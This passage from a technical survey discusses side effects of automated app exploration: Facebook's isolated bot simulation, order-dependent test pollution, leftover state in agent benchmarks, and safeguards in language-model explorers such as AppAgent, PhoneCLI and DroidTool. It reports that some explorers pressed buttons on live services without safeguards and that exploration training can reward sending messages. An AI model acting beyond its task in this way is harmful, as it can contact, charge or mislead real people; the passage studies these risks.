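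The same analysis works on other screens. Suppose an app shows a contact's photo story and lets the contact see who has viewed it. Looking at the photo is an observation. Opening the story is an action, because it adds a name to the list of viewers, and also an event, because the contact can see the name. If the app moves on to the next story every five seconds, waiting also opens stories. With an explorer as slow as DroidAgent, three more could open before the model produced its next action.

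On a shop's page for a pair of shoes, reading the price is an observation. Opening the page is an action if the shop adds the shoes to the account's "recently viewed" list, though only the account's owner sees the change. Choosing a size looks more like an action, but it may change only the display. Adding the shoes to the basket is an action, and if the shop reserves stock for baskets, it may also affect other shoppers, who see the last pair sell out. An explorer can't reliably tell these cases apart by looking at the buttons.

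### Three kinds of bot

A read-only bot can observe the platform's state but can't perform any action. Ahlgren and colleagues say such a bot can potentially work with real data, because by design it can't cause side effects. A writer bot can perform actions, so it may affect the state it acts on. A fully isolated bot can neither read nor write any part of the state that would affect real users' experience.

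A fully isolated bot isn't necessarily read-only. On a network of invented people, it can write as much as it likes.

A layer called the mechanism sits between the bots and the platform and controls what each bot can do and see. It can slow a bot down, hide information from it or remove an action. It can also add features that Facebook hasn't released, or imitate a new privacy rule so that engineers can see how the bots respond before anyone changes the platform.

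The mechanism controls individual operations, unlike Android's package restriction, so it can let a bot read messages without letting it send them. But it depends on someone classifying the operations correctly. If a programmer listed "get message" as an observation, a supposedly read-only bot would mark real people's messages as read.

Writer bots also need other accounts to write to, so part of Facebook's plan for isolating them was to generate large synthetic social networks, with invented accounts and connections that resemble those of real users. By August 2023, according to Alshahwan and colleagues, Meta kept more than 86,000 test accounts for automated testing. Another 82,000 were in the Test Universe, a simulated version of its platforms where employees try out features by hand.

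These networks also avoid the problem of the empty app. In Meta's comparison, Sapienz covered 38% more code with populated accounts than with new ones. Across ten versions of each app, it found 560 crashes with the populated accounts and 260 with the new ones. The new accounts still reached some code that the populated ones missed, such as the introduction for new users. All the apps in the comparison were social ones, where friends and messages matter most, so the gain would probably be smaller in a calculator or a notes app.

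### What the bots could have harmed

Real users were the first of three things WW had to protect from its bots. Facebook used its own privacy rules and the mechanism to keep the bots away from real users' accounts.

Test bots can also affect people who work for the platform. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which one WW bot posts something that breaks the rules and another reports it. The report enters the same review process as a real user's report, which may send it to a human reviewer. Meta has a third bot play the reviewer. Without that bot, each test could take up an employee's time, even though no ordinary user sees the post.

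The second was production measurements, the figures Facebook uses to see how the live platform is doing. If bots send thousands of messages, the total rises and a real drop may go unnoticed. The platform therefore has to identify bot accounts and separate their records from those of real users. Facebook's existing configuration tools could do this with few changes to the live code.

The third was the platform's reliability. The bots ran on the same infrastructure as real users, so they might have crashed it or used too much of its computing capacity. Ahlgren and colleagues discuss reducing this risk but not eliminating it.

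A read-only bot can still cause the second and third kinds of harm. A page view may increase the visitor count even if it leaves the page unchanged, and a million page views use computing capacity. Reading real data also raises a privacy problem. VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built* (2020) reports that read-only bots were an exception to the isolation and had "privacy-preserving" access to the real Facebook, but doesn't explain how that access worked. The privacy risk is greater with a language-model explorer, which may copy what it reads into notes that other agents use later.

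### Evidence that the isolation worked

Facebook (2020) said in July, when the project was still at the research stage, that the bots could not interact with real users or affect their experience. Alshahwan and colleagues also describe the test accounts as completely isolated from real users. But neither they nor Ahlgren and colleagues report measuring this isolation, for instance by counting messages or notifications that reached real accounts by mistake.

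*Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) presents a system for testing WW itself. About half of the online tests were flaky, meaning they could pass or fail without any change to the code, compared with none when the simulation ran offline. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, another paper on WW, discusses how to measure and check a simulation's output.

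The evidence that WW's bots are isolated from real users therefore consists mainly of the system's design and Facebook's own statements. The design is sensible, and none of these sources mentions a bot reaching a real user. But Facebook also had a reason not to discuss what its bots did. The Independent's *Facebook builds bots so it can watch how they harass each other* reports that Mark Harman, one of WW's developers, said the bots had already behaved strangely but would not give details for fear of tipping off scammers. Nothing suggests that this behaviour affected anyone outside the simulation.

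### An explorer that sees only the screen

When a language-model agent explores an app through its normal interface, nothing separates actions that only read data from actions that change it. The same kind of tap can open a help page, mark a message as read or place an order, so either the service has to build in the separation or the agent has to infer it.

Facebook offers outside developers something close to a small synthetic network. Its *Test Users* page, updated in April 2026, describes simulated accounts that can interact only with one another and with people who have a role in developing the same app. Real users can't see what these accounts post. Each app can have only ten of them, and developers may use them only to test their own app's connection to Facebook. Facebook had also temporarily stopped letting apps create new ones. Someone who wants an agent to learn Facebook itself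 therefore can't rely on these accounts.

Other sites would have to cooperate too. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes language-model agents that imitate visitors to live websites. Some sites blocked the agents as bots, and testing anything behind a login would have required a test account from the site.

Some services let outside programs connect with read-only permission. An agent connecting this way would resemble a read-only bot, but it would bypass the screens it was supposed to learn.

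On the web, an operator could try filtering the agent's traffic instead. Browsers use GET requests mainly to fetch data, and other types, such as POST, to submit it. Blocking everything except GET would stop many purchases and messages. But some changes would still get through, because a site can mark a message as read when the browser fetches it. The filter would also break some harmless pages, since many sites use POST to load ordinary content.

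The agent is left to guess from the screen whether an action changes anything, but language models still miss many risky buttons, and opening a photo story may change nothing on the viewer's own screen. A second account could help, because some changes are visible only to other users. If the operator controls both accounts, one agent can open the story and another can check whether the first account appears in the list of viewers.

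*Breaking Single-Tester Limits* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has much of what this would need, though it was built for testing rather than learning. The system gives each language-model agent its own virtual phone and has the agents call, invite and answer one another. Another agent, the Observer, sees what happened on all the phones and looks for mistakes after every two actions. Recording which actions on one phone caused changes on another would be a fairly small addition.

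The system completed 83% of 41 tasks in apps such as Snapchat and WeChat, while Monkey, running for two hours on several phones, completed 7%. This supports the suspicion that language-model explorers complete more of the actions they start, including contacting people. The comparison isn't a fair measure of free exploration, though, because the agents had instructions for each task and Monkey had none. In *Agent for User*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2025) report using similar agents on TikTok's testing platform, where the most frequently tested tasks include paying another user.

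Feng, Wang and colleagues also found that pressing Back can't reverse some interactions, such as declining an invitation. Their system restarts the task and repeats the steps up to the mistake, which can include sending the invitation again. This does no harm when the operator controls both accounts.

An agent can't detect every effect of its actions from a second account. It wouldn't see that a report had reached a reviewer's queue, that a page view had distorted the site's statistics, or that adding the last pair of shoes to its basket had kept someone else from buying them. If the agent sees no change from the second account, it should record only that it saw none, since the button may still be unsafe.

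## Order-dependent tests and how one run corrupts the next

An explorer that misses the effect of its own action can also spoil its next run. The same problem occurs in software tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. If one test leaves a setting changed, a later test may fail even though the code is fine. A programmer will probably investigate the failed test first, although the fault is in the earlier one.

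### Polluters, victims and cleaners

Shi, Lam and colleagues (2019) name the tests involved in *iFixFlakies*. A victim passes when it runs alone but fails after certain other tests. A polluter is a test, or occasionally a group of tests, that leaves behind a change causing the victim to fail. A cleaner undoes that change, so the victim passes if the cleaner runs between it and the polluter.

In the open-source project Elastic-Job, for example, one test started a job and never shut it down. Another test, which checked how the program handled shutdowns, failed if it ran afterwards. A third test happened to shut down a job with the same name, so the shutdown test passed if the third test ran in between.

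Some order-dependent tests instead fail alone and pass only after another test has set up something they need. Shi and colleagues call these tests brittle.

Their tool, also called iFixFlakies, repairs such tests automatically. For a victim, it needs one order in which the test passes and one in which it fails, and then works as follows:

1. It runs the test alone ten times to make sure the result is consistent.
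2. It removes tests from the failing order until only those needed to cause the failure remain. These are the polluter.
3. It tries other tests between the polluter and the victim until it finds a cleaner.
4. It copies the cleaner's code into the victim or the polluter and deletes every line that isn't needed.

The researchers started with 184 tests that seemed to depend on order. They left out 71 because the developers had already fixed the order or isolated the tests, and three more for technical reasons. Of the remaining 110, 100 were victims and ten were brittle. Ninety-one of the victims had only one known polluter. The tool repaired all ten brittle tests and the 48 victims for which it found cleaners, 58 in total. About 70% of the repairs it generated were a single statement. When the paper came out, developers had accepted repairs for 21 tests and rejected none.

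The proportions may not be typical, because 71 of the 100 victims came from two projects. In one of them, WildFly, a single polluter caused all 43 victims to fail.

No existing test could serve as a cleaner for the other 52 victims. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proposed ODRepair for such cases, a tool that identifies what the polluter changed in the computer's memory and generates commands to change it back.

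### Comparing the state before and after a test

A programmer can use iFixFlakies only after a test has failed, but PolDet, the tool Gyori and colleagues built, can find a polluter before it has any victims.

One example comes from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. One of its tests changed a stored folder name and left it changed. Programmers later added another test that relied on the original name, but both tests passed because the new one ran first. Java 7 then changed the order in which tests ran, and the new test began to fail intermittently.

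PolDet would have caught the polluter on the day it was written. Before and after each test, it copies the parts of memory that later tests can also reach, and computes a hash (a short code that changes if a file's contents do) for each file in certain folders. It then reports any difference, with the name of the file or the location of the changed value.

Gyori and colleagues ran PolDet on 6,105 tests from 26 Java projects. It reported 575 tests as polluters, or 324 after the researchers excluded some known sources of irrelevant changes, such as internal counters. They inspected the 324 by hand and judged that, for 194 of them, someone could write a reasonable test that would pass if run before the reported test and fail if run after it.

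The other 130 reports, or 40%, were false alarms. A common cause was a value that the program calculates only when it first needs it. This changes memory but would not affect the result of any reasonable test. All these reports concerned memory. Only eight tests left changes in files, and in each case the change was a temporary file that the test had failed to delete.

PolDet's comparison made the tests take about 4.5 times as long on average, and over 1,000 times as long in one project. Programmers could save most of this time by checking only new tests, since an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that 78% of polluting tests had polluted since they were added. PolDet doesn't check databases or network services, where phone apps keep much of their state.

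### A calendar in the wrong time zone

Suppose a test phone's calendar app shows a dentist's appointment at 3 p.m. New York time, and the phone also has an email from the dentist confirming the time. In run A, an explorer tries out the calendar's settings, switches the app to Los Angeles time and doesn't switch it back. The calendar now shows the appointment at noon.

In run B, the explorer opens the appointment, compares it with the email and notes, "This calendar shows events three hours early." The app does not do this in ordinary use. A later agent that trusts the note might enter a 3 p.m. meeting as 6 p.m. to compensate.

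Run A is the polluter. Run B is the victim, because it would have recorded the correct time if it had run alone. If run C happens to set the calendar to New York time and leave it there, C is a cleaner, and running A, C, then B produces a correct note.

Real apps have settings with equally remote effects. *Preference-Wise Testing for Android Applications* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes a weather app, GoodWeather, that crashed if someone chose a new location while an option for its home-screen widget was on. The option was off by default, and nothing connected it to the screen that crashed. An explorer that turned it on in one run and triggered the crash in the next would have no obvious way to find the cause.

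But the GoodWeather crash was a real fault, and an explorer that always started with the default settings would have missed it. Lu and colleagues' tool reran existing tests under different settings in 30 apps and found five more faults than the original tests had. Leftover settings can therefore be informative if somebody knows they are there. In the calendar example, "events appear three hours early when the app is set to Los Angeles time" would be a correct and useful note.

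#### Running in a different order

If run B goes before run A, B's note is correct. An operator who tries both orders gets two contradictory notes, a sign that something is wrong.

With many runs, the operator could shuffle them at random. Run A comes before run B in half of all possible orders, but cleaners make the error less likely to appear. Suppose there are k cleaners. Run B goes wrong only if run A is the last of the polluter and the cleaners to run before it. If we ignore all the other runs, this means A must come directly before B among k + 2 runs, which has a probability of

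1 / (k + 2)

In Apache Struts, one of the projects Shi and colleagues studied, each victim had one polluter and an average of 16 cleaners. If the tests could run in any order, a victim with 16 cleaners would fail in one of every 18 orders, and 20 random orders would miss the problem about 32% of the time. *Systematically Producing Test Orders to Detect Order-Dependent Flaky Tests* (2023) proposes choosing the orders systematically, because random orders can't guarantee finding every such test.

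Reordering is harder with a language-model explorer because its notes can differ between identical runs. If run B gets the time wrong once in ten attempts even on a clean phone, one wrong note after run A is weak evidence that run A caused the error. Five wrong notes in five attempts would be convincing, since chance alone would produce that only once in 100,000 times. But the operator would have to repeat both runs five times, and language-model explorers are slow.

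#### Comparing states and resetting

Comparing the calendar's settings before and after run A would show the new time zone without the need for run B. It would also pick up harmless changes, such as an updated list of recently opened screens, and so produce false alarms like PolDet's.

Restoring a snapshot between the runs would prevent the wrong note, but it wouldn't reveal that run A had changed anything. Gyori and colleagues make a similar point about VMVM, a tool that restores memory after every test without reporting whether the memory had changed. This is another reason to compare states before each reset.

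### Leftover state in agent benchmarks

Similarly, replaying the recorded actions in *AndroidFlux* failed to recreate 15 of the 80 mistakes. The researchers call state left by earlier tasks "a primary source" of the mismatch, but don't say how many of the 15 cases it caused.

One cause, they explain, is that some Android screens sort apps by most recent use. The agents had originally done the tasks in a series, and the earlier tasks had changed the order of the list. When the researchers replayed one task alone, the list was in a different order, and the same touch could open a different app. The recordings resembled what Shi and colleagues call brittle tests, because they worked only after the earlier tasks had run.

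A fixed starting point didn't remove all the variation. The researchers ran six models four times each on a standard set of 116 phone tasks, using the same emulator snapshot, app versions, task list and random seeds. Two models completed the same number of tasks every time, but another's success rate ranged from 52% to 57%. When the models had to recover from mistakes, the gap between a model's best and worst runs reached 8.75 percentage points.

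The causes they identified included leftover caches, permission boxes and lists of recent apps. Others, such as a screenshot taken before an animation had finished, had nothing to do with earlier tasks, so these figures don't measure how much of the variation came from state pollution. The figures are still a reason to be cautious about a benchmark that ranks one agent a few points above another after a single run.

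### How AppWorld checks for unintended changes

AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, avoids leftover state by starting each task with a fresh copy of its database. It also compares databases to catch side effects. According to *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a version that adds conversations with a simulated user, each task has a program that prepares the database and a set of tests that compare its first and last states. The agent can take any route, but it passes only if it made all the expected changes and no unexpected ones.

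Suppose the task is to return a shirt. If the agent returns the shirt but also cancels an order for shoes, it fails. A checker that looks only for the returned shirt would pass it.

Agents have improved greatly on these tasks. The best agent on the *AppWorld Challenge* leaderboard, which lists models from 2023 and 2024, used GPT-4o and completed 30.2% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original tasks they built on. Those tasks came from only 34 of the challenge scenarios, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

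An agent can fail by doing too little as well as too much, so neither figure is a rate of collateral damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counts unauthorised changes separately from other failures, which makes its count more useful here.

Like that count, an AppWorld-style check is hard to apply to exploration, because no specific task determines which changes to expect. One solution is to infer the expected changes from the actions. In *HyperAgent*, Zhai, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the preconditions and effects of AppWorld operations from their documentation, and had people check the results. Their aim was to help agents plan, but an operator could use such a list to separate the changes an explorer's actions should have caused from unexpected ones. Most apps don't document their buttons this way, so the operator would have to build the list during exploration.

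Comparing the first and last states also misses changes that cancel out. An explorer might create a meeting, invite a colleague and then delete the meeting. The calendar is back to how it began, but the colleague may have received an invitation and a cancellation. AppWorld contains the digital activity of about 100 simulated people, so messages to them should appear in its database, but a tester using a real phone can't check the recipient's inbox.

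### State that the tester can't read

Even on a simulated phone, checking an app's stored data requires knowing where the app keeps it. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tests whether agents can do the same task in several apps, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m. in different clock apps. Its checkers read the app's stored data, the screen or both. Apps may store alarms differently, so the researchers kept a task-app pair only if they could write an equivalent check for it.

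An explorer's operator can't be so selective, because the point is to learn unfamiliar apps. Hashing the files, as PolDet does, would at least show that something had changed, without requiring anyone to understand the format. But apps write to their files constantly, so hashing would raise many false alarms. Hashing also requires access to the app's private files, which an operator can get on a suitable emulator but usually not on an ordinary phone.

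Data stored on servers is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the calendar company stores the time zone with the user's account. Comparing the phone's files might show the change, if the app keeps a local copy, or might show nothing. Restoring a snapshot would help only until the app next synced, as with a draft deleted online.

A cleaner can reset a setting stored on a server, which restoring a snapshot of the phone can't do. If an agent opens the calendar's settings and selects New York, the app sends the change to the server. Cleaners are therefore useful even if the operator can easily restore the phone. They still can't retract an invitation that someone has read, and more than half of the victims in Shi and colleagues' study had no ready-made cleaner. A language-model agent could probably act as a cleaner if the operator told it exactly what to restore.

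Without access to the server, the operator could find out what to restore by having an agent visit the same screens before and after each run, such as the settings, calendar and sent messages, and compare what they show. This covers only what the account can see, and opening some screens may itself change something. But it needs no help from the app's developer, and it would have shown the time zone change.

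### Notes that survive a reset

A language-model explorer also carries state from one task to the next in its own notes. This is deliberate, because the agent explores in order to produce those notes. In *From Interaction to Capability* (2026), for example, the agent's record of its current task is cleared before the next one, but the reusable operators it has learned and reviewed remain available.

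Suppose the operator restores the test phone after run B. The calendar is back on New York time, but the agent's memory still contains the note about events appearing three hours early. The note is now a polluter itself. If several agents share their notes, it can mislead agents on phones that run A never changed. This is an inference from how stored notes work, not a measured result.

Repeating a run is a better check than comparing the notes from before and after it. The comparison is easy because the operator can read all the notes, but it doesn't help much, since every new note is a change and most are presumably correct. To repeat run B, the operator can restore the phone, give the same task to an agent that hasn't seen the earlier notes, and compare what it writes with what the first agent wrote. An agent that had read the note might see the correct time and assume that the email was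 wrong.

Repeating every run would double the time spent exploring, so it makes sense to start with notes that affect actions with serious consequences. If an agent saves reusable routines, the operator could also check each one when it is first saved, much as Gyori and colleagues recommend for new tests. This would mean running the routine once on a clean phone and comparing the states before and after. An app update could make that check out of date.

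Deleting a wrong note may not be enough either. Another agent may already have read it and written its own note, "Add three hours when entering a meeting," which remains if the operator deletes only the original. Each note should therefore list the snapshot it describes, the run that produced it, and the earlier notes the agent had read. An operator who discovers that run A changed the time zone can then find the notes from run B and everything that later agents based on them.

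Without such records, the safest remedy is to save a copy of the notes with each snapshot of the phone and restore both together. This removes the false note but also discards everything correct the agents have learned since the snapshot.

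## Language-model explorers and what they took from testing tools

Agents that write such notes often explore much as testing tools do, though they have adopted those tools' methods more fully than their safeguards. Some of the same people built both. Yuanchun Li, first author on the DroidBot paper, also worked on AutoDroid and LLM-Explorer, two systems that gather knowledge for agents. LLM-Explorer runs on top of DroidBot.

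### Notes from random clicks and trial tasks

*AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a program that clicked random buttons in 13 Android apps for half an hour to an hour each. Most of the apps were simple open-source tools, such as a calendar, a dialler and a text-messaging app. The program recorded which button led to which screen, and a language model then used this record to describe what each button was for.

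These notes help when the route to a function isn't obvious. To delete every event in the calendar, an agent has to press "More options" and then "Settings", and neither label mentions events. From AutoDroid's notes, the agent learns that "More options" leads to a page where it can delete all events. With GPT-4, AutoDroid completed 71.3% of 158 tasks, nearly 40 percentage points more than an earlier method using the same model. The researchers graded each action against steps people had recorded, so a different but correct route counted as a failure.

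In the calendar example, a random explorer that finds the button for deleting all events may also press it. When AutoDroid carries out a user's task, it asks for confirmation before an action that could change the user's data or something on a server. In five apps, its model caught 80.5% of the risky actions, and 75% of the actions it flagged were risky. But Wen and colleagues describe this check only for tasks, not for the random clicking beforehand. The protection during exploration was presumably the virtual phone they used, which they planned to release as a snapshot that others could restore.

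AppAgent lets the language model choose what to press. Zhang and colleagues gave it a task in an unfamiliar app, and it explored until it had finished the task or taken 40 steps. Their ten apps included Gmail, Telegram, Twitter and the shopping app Temu, which connect to live services, so a mistaken press could have affected a real person or shop. They mention no emulator, test account, forbidden buttons or reset when describing the exploration. AppAgent did press Back when it landed on an irrelevant page, such as an advertisement, but it did so to save time.

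AppAgent could also learn by watching a person use the app. With notes from these demonstrations, it completed 84.4% of its 45 test tasks, compared with 73.3% when it had explored alone and 95.6% when it used manuals written by people. The demonstrations added only five completed tasks over exploring alone, and somebody has to demonstrate every app. But watching a person also avoids most of the side effects of exploring, because the person usually knows what a button does before pressing it.

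### Merging similar screens and buttons

LLM-Explorer is designed to avoid doing the same thing twice. It treats two screens as the same if they contain the same elements, ignoring details such as text, selection and scroll position. Zhao and colleagues also tried using a language model to judge whether two screens matched, but the fixed rule worked better. They use the language model to group buttons instead. On a calculator, for example, it puts the digits in one group and the arithmetic symbols in another, and LLM-Explorer tries one button from each.

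The two-hour runs used both phones and emulators. Grouping made the explorer cheap as well as thorough. Its language-model fees averaged 11 cents per app, compared with $16.31 for DroidAgent.

Grouping should also reduce repeated side effects. If a contact list has 200 Call buttons and the model groups them, the explorer calls one person rather than 200. Grouping doesn't prevent the first call, and the model can group different buttons by mistake. LLM-Explorer once treated "Privacy policy" and "Third-party licenses" as the same kind of button and never opened the licenses. If it grouped a dangerous button with a harmless one, it could record the dangerous one as harmless in its notes.

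LLM-Explorer also returns to the app it is exploring whenever a press opens another app. This is weaker than Monkey's package restriction, which stops the other app's screen from opening, but it has a similar drawback. In the Contacts app, the number pad belongs to a separate dialler, so LLM-Explorer turned back and never found the screen for adding a dialled number to a contact. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting it explore further outside the app, which would allow it to find such screens but loosen the limit on leaving the app.

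GUI-explorer (2025) records transitions, each made up of the screen before an action, the action itself and the screen afterwards. It mines them for knowledge of what an app's elements do, which an agent later receives as text. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026) describes a similar analysis of consecutive transitions that produces a graph instead. A transition contains only what appeared on the explorer's own screen, so neither the text nor the graph would show that a press had sent a notification to a stranger.

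LLM-Explorer can miss even changes that are visible on the screen. It ignores whether an option is selected when it compares screens, so it may mark a switch it has just turned on as "ineffective". *UI-KOBE* (2026) describes an explorer that would record that the switch is now on. If an action leaves this explorer on the same page, it records what changed in a structured description of the page. It also performs only one action before looking again, so it is clear which action caused the change. Someone cleaning up after the run could use this record to turn the switch off, although the researchers built it to help agents navigate.

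Some explorers limit what they press. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) describes one that runs on dedicated physical phones. It never presses anything it recognises as an advertisement, presses only a few items in a long list of similar content, and tries to return to the previous screen after each press. These rules save time, and avoiding advertisements probably also keeps it away from some sign-up pages and shops. The rules don't exclude buttons that send, buy or delete.

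### Turning an explored app into commands

PhoneCLI draws most directly on the testing tools, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. It opens an app, lists the elements on the first screen, activates them one by one and records where each leads. It repeats this on the screens it finds, up to three levels deep and 50 screens in total. This takes about ten minutes per app on an emulator.

Exploration of nine apps found 320 screens and 2,822 elements. A language model then added descriptions, and PhoneCLI compiled the resulting map into commands that an agent can call. With Qwen3.7-Plus, an agent completed 63.0% of 138 tasks using PhoneCLI and 50.7% without it. With the stronger Kimi K3, it completed 69.6% with PhoneCLI and 68.8% without, a difference of one task, though PhoneCLI also slightly reduced the number of steps. A strong model may therefore gain too little from exploring some apps to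 justify much risk.

PhoneCLI probably changed a lot on the phone while exploring. Of the 288 operations it recorded in the Settings app, 190 were final actions, such as flipping a switch, rather than ways to reach another screen. Jiang and colleagues restored a clean snapshot before every task in their evaluation, but they don't describe doing so during exploration, and they don't report barring PhoneCLI from any buttons. Changes to the emulator's own settings would not have affected anything outside it. But if PhoneCLI switched something off early, it may have mapped later screens with it still off.

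Exploring more screens didn't always help. Raising the limit from 10 screens to 50 increased the agent's success rate in Settings from 87.0% to 95.7%, but at 100 screens it fell to 78.3% because the longer list of commands made it harder to choose the right one. This is a good reason to stop exploring early, apart from any concern about side effects, and stopping early also means fewer presses.

PhoneCLI's commands can tap the wrong button. To reach a screen, PhoneCLI closes the app, reopens it and taps a series of fixed positions without reading the display. It checks that it has reached the right screen only after those taps. If an update has put a Delete button where a menu used to be, PhoneCLI taps Delete before it checks. During those taps, the agent uses no more information about the screen than Monkey does. When the researchers removed the check, the success rate fell by 12.3 percentage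 points, so reaching the wrong screen was evidently not rare.

The table shows how far each team's description of its exploration covers safeguards.

| System | Apps | Length of exploration | Safeguards described |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid | 13 | 30 to 60 minutes per app | Virtual phone with a snapshot |
| AppAgent | 10 | Up to 40 steps | None, apart from leaving irrelevant pages |
| LLM-Explorer | 20 | 2 hours per app | Return to the app being explored; emulators for some runs |
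| PhoneCLI | 9 | About 10 minutes per app | Emulator |

None of these descriptions mentions Android's monkey flag, marked network traffic or a comparison of the device before and after a run. The researchers may have felt little need for these safeguards because they used emulators, but an emulator doesn't protect other people who use the same online service.

### DroidTool's rules for test data

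*Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* describes much more careful rules. It presents DroidTool, a system that writes small Python programs, called tools, that read or change an app's stored data directly. An agent can then add an alarm in one step instead of tapping through several screens.

First, a person writes a document explaining where the app keeps its data. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then uses the document to propose and write tools. It also writes tests for the tools and repairs those that fail, for up to eight rounds.

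DroidTool mostly works on databases rather than buttons, but like an explorer, it may have to delete data to test an action. For example, it has to delete an alarm to find out whether a tool for deleting alarms works. Software testers solve this problem with fixtures, data created for a test that the test may change or delete.

DroidTool's instructions tell the model that writes the tests to:

- give test data a recognisable name, and change only data that the test created or that clearly belongs to it;
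- note a setting's original value before changing it, then restore that value and check that it is back;
- read the data again after creating, changing or deleting something;
- skip a tool if there is nothing safe to try it on, and describe the missing fixture.

The model is not allowed to get around the last rule by deleting an item that doesn't exist, such as number 99999. That would be harmless but would show only that the tool can return an error. The model should also avoid tools that delete everything, unless there is nothing to delete or all the data belongs to the test.

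If the available tools can't read a setting's exact original value, the test may still change the setting and leave it in a "conservative safe state". The phone can therefore end up different from how it started, even if the model follows every instruction.

#### Creating and deleting an alarm

The researchers publish the code of four tools for the phone's Clock app, which create, list, update and delete alarms. A test that followed the rules could go like this:

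1. DroidTool starts an emulator from the base snapshot, which has all the apps installed, and opens Clock once so that the app sets up its storage.
2. The test lists the alarms. It accepts any number of them, because the phone may already have some.
3. It creates an alarm for 6:45 labelled "Instrumentation Test". The tool closes Clock, copies the database to the computer, adds the alarm and copies the database back. It returns the new alarm's identification number, say 7.
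4. The test lists the alarms again and checks that number 7 has the right time and label.
5. It deletes number 7.
6. It lists the alarms once more and checks that the test alarm has gone.

A full test would also change the alarm before deleting it. The deletion uses the number from step 3, so it removes only the alarm the test created. Deleting the alarm also tests the delete tool and cleans up after the test.

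The code for creating an alarm also uses Android Monkey, a testing tool based on an idea from 1983. If Clock has no database yet, the code opens the app by running Monkey, restricted to the Clock package and a single event.

The clean-up can fail. If the tool adds the alarm but crashes before returning the alarm's number, DroidTool never deletes the alarm, because it skips any step that depends on a failed one. DroidTool starts a fresh emulator from the snapshot for each group of tools that work on the same data, so the leftover alarm doesn't affect other groups, but it could affect later tests in its own group.

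#### What reading back can miss

Reading data back is a good check that something has changed, but it may not show whether the change was right. Clock stores an alarm's repeat days as a single number in which each binary digit stands for a day. If the model used the wrong digit for Monday, the create tool would store the wrong number, the list tool would return the same number, and the test would pass even though the alarm would ring on the wrong day.

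A deletion can also be incomplete. Clock keeps alarms in one table and related entries in another. The delete tool is written to clear both, but the list tool reads only the first, so the last step would pass even if entries remained in the second. A check of Clock's own screen might catch some of these mistakes. The researchers list such checks as future work.

#### Obedience to the rules

The researchers don't measure how often the generated tests followed the rules. A program checks each test for valid tool names, data types and references to earlier steps. The researchers don't say that it checks whether the data belongs to the test, so a test that deleted someone's existing alarm could apparently pass. The model has to write a note explaining why each step is safe, but the note is only the model's own assessment.

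The researchers could check this fairly easily because the emulator starts from a known snapshot. They could compare its databases before and after each group of tests and count the changes to data the tests didn't create, much as PolDet does for ordinary software tests. They could also count how often a test left something behind.

They do measure how well the tests identify working tools. The model proposed 121 tools, and 113 passed when they tested related tools in sequence, as in the alarm example. When every test started from a fresh snapshot and couldn't use another test's data, only 82 passed, partly because there was often nothing safe to update or delete. A third method replaced the phone with stand-ins and passed 101. It rejected a working tool for searching notes because the stand-in behaved unrealistically.

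Tools tested in sequence were also more reliable. When agents called them, 90% of the calls ran without an error, compared with 79% for tools tested separately. So fixtures are worth having even when side effects don't matter.

These rules have been tested under easy conditions. The researchers excluded apps that keep their main data on remote servers, such as social media, because they wanted data they could reach reliably. Deleting a test post would undo much less of its effect than deleting a test alarm would.

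### Fixtures for an explorer that uses the screen

For comparison, the same researchers had an agent explore apps through the screen and write guides to them. The agent had three assignments in each app: to look around the main screens, to change one safe and reversible setting, and to create, edit and delete an item such as a note. It put a unique label in the item's name so that it wouldn't confuse the item with data already on the phone.

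This is close to what a fixture rule for a language-model explorer would look like. It needs no access to the app's database and no help from its developer. However, in the settings assignment as described, the agent makes a reversible change and confirms the new value, but isn't told to change it back.

A second call to the model turned the recordings into a guide listing safe ways to look around the app and controls that might send, share, buy or delete something. Agents completed 71.4% of tasks with the guides and 74.7% without them, but results varied enough between runs that the difference could be chance.

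### The case for fewer safeguards

Someone might argue that a language model is a safer explorer than Monkey because it takes fewer actions and understands what the buttons say.

There is strong evidence that language-model explorers perform fewer actions than Monkey. At the average speeds Zhao and colleagues report, DroidAgent performs about 380 actions in two hours, LLM-Explorer about 1,400 and Monkey about 9,000, though elsewhere they say Monkey performed more than 20,000. If every action were equally risky, Monkey would cause at least 24 times as many side effects as DroidAgent. Merging similar buttons should cut repeated side effects further.

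Language models recognise many risky buttons, though far from all. This understanding can help an explorer avoid them only if the model chooses the actions, as in AppAgent and DroidAgent, and its instructions give it a reason to hold back. In AutoDroid, LLM-Explorer and PhoneCLI, the model doesn't decide which button to press during exploration. AutoDroid clicks at random, LLM-Explorer picks at random among the groups it hasn't tried, and PhoneCLI goes through the elements in order. The model may understand what "Delete all" means, but that doesn't affect whether these explorers press it.

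Training agents to explore more broadly may also erode the advantage of taking fewer actions. Agents trained only to complete tasks explore narrowly, which limits the damage they can do. Ye and colleagues broaden this exploration by running an agent several times, comparing each run's checkpoint score with the group's average, and making the behaviour in runs that score above it more likely.

Suppose an agent explores a messaging app four times. In three runs it finds 5 of 10 checkpoints. In the fourth it sends a message, sees what happens and finds 7. The average score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the fourth run's relative score is

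(0.70 − 0.55) / 0.087 ≈ 1.7

The other three get about −0.6. Training would therefore make sending a message more likely. Outside a simulation, the designer would have to add a penalty or make sure the message couldn't reach anyone.

### The case for more safeguards

Language models arguably need more safeguards than random testers because they can sign in, fill in forms and complete orders, which random testers rarely manage.

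There is good evidence that language models help explorers fill in forms. When LLM-Explorer created a contact, it made the email address match the invented name, John Doe. Zhao and colleagues say such text helped the tool pass the apps' input checks.

They also report how many activities, or screens, the explorers reached in each app. Converting their percentages into numbers gives these results for the two apps most likely to contact someone:

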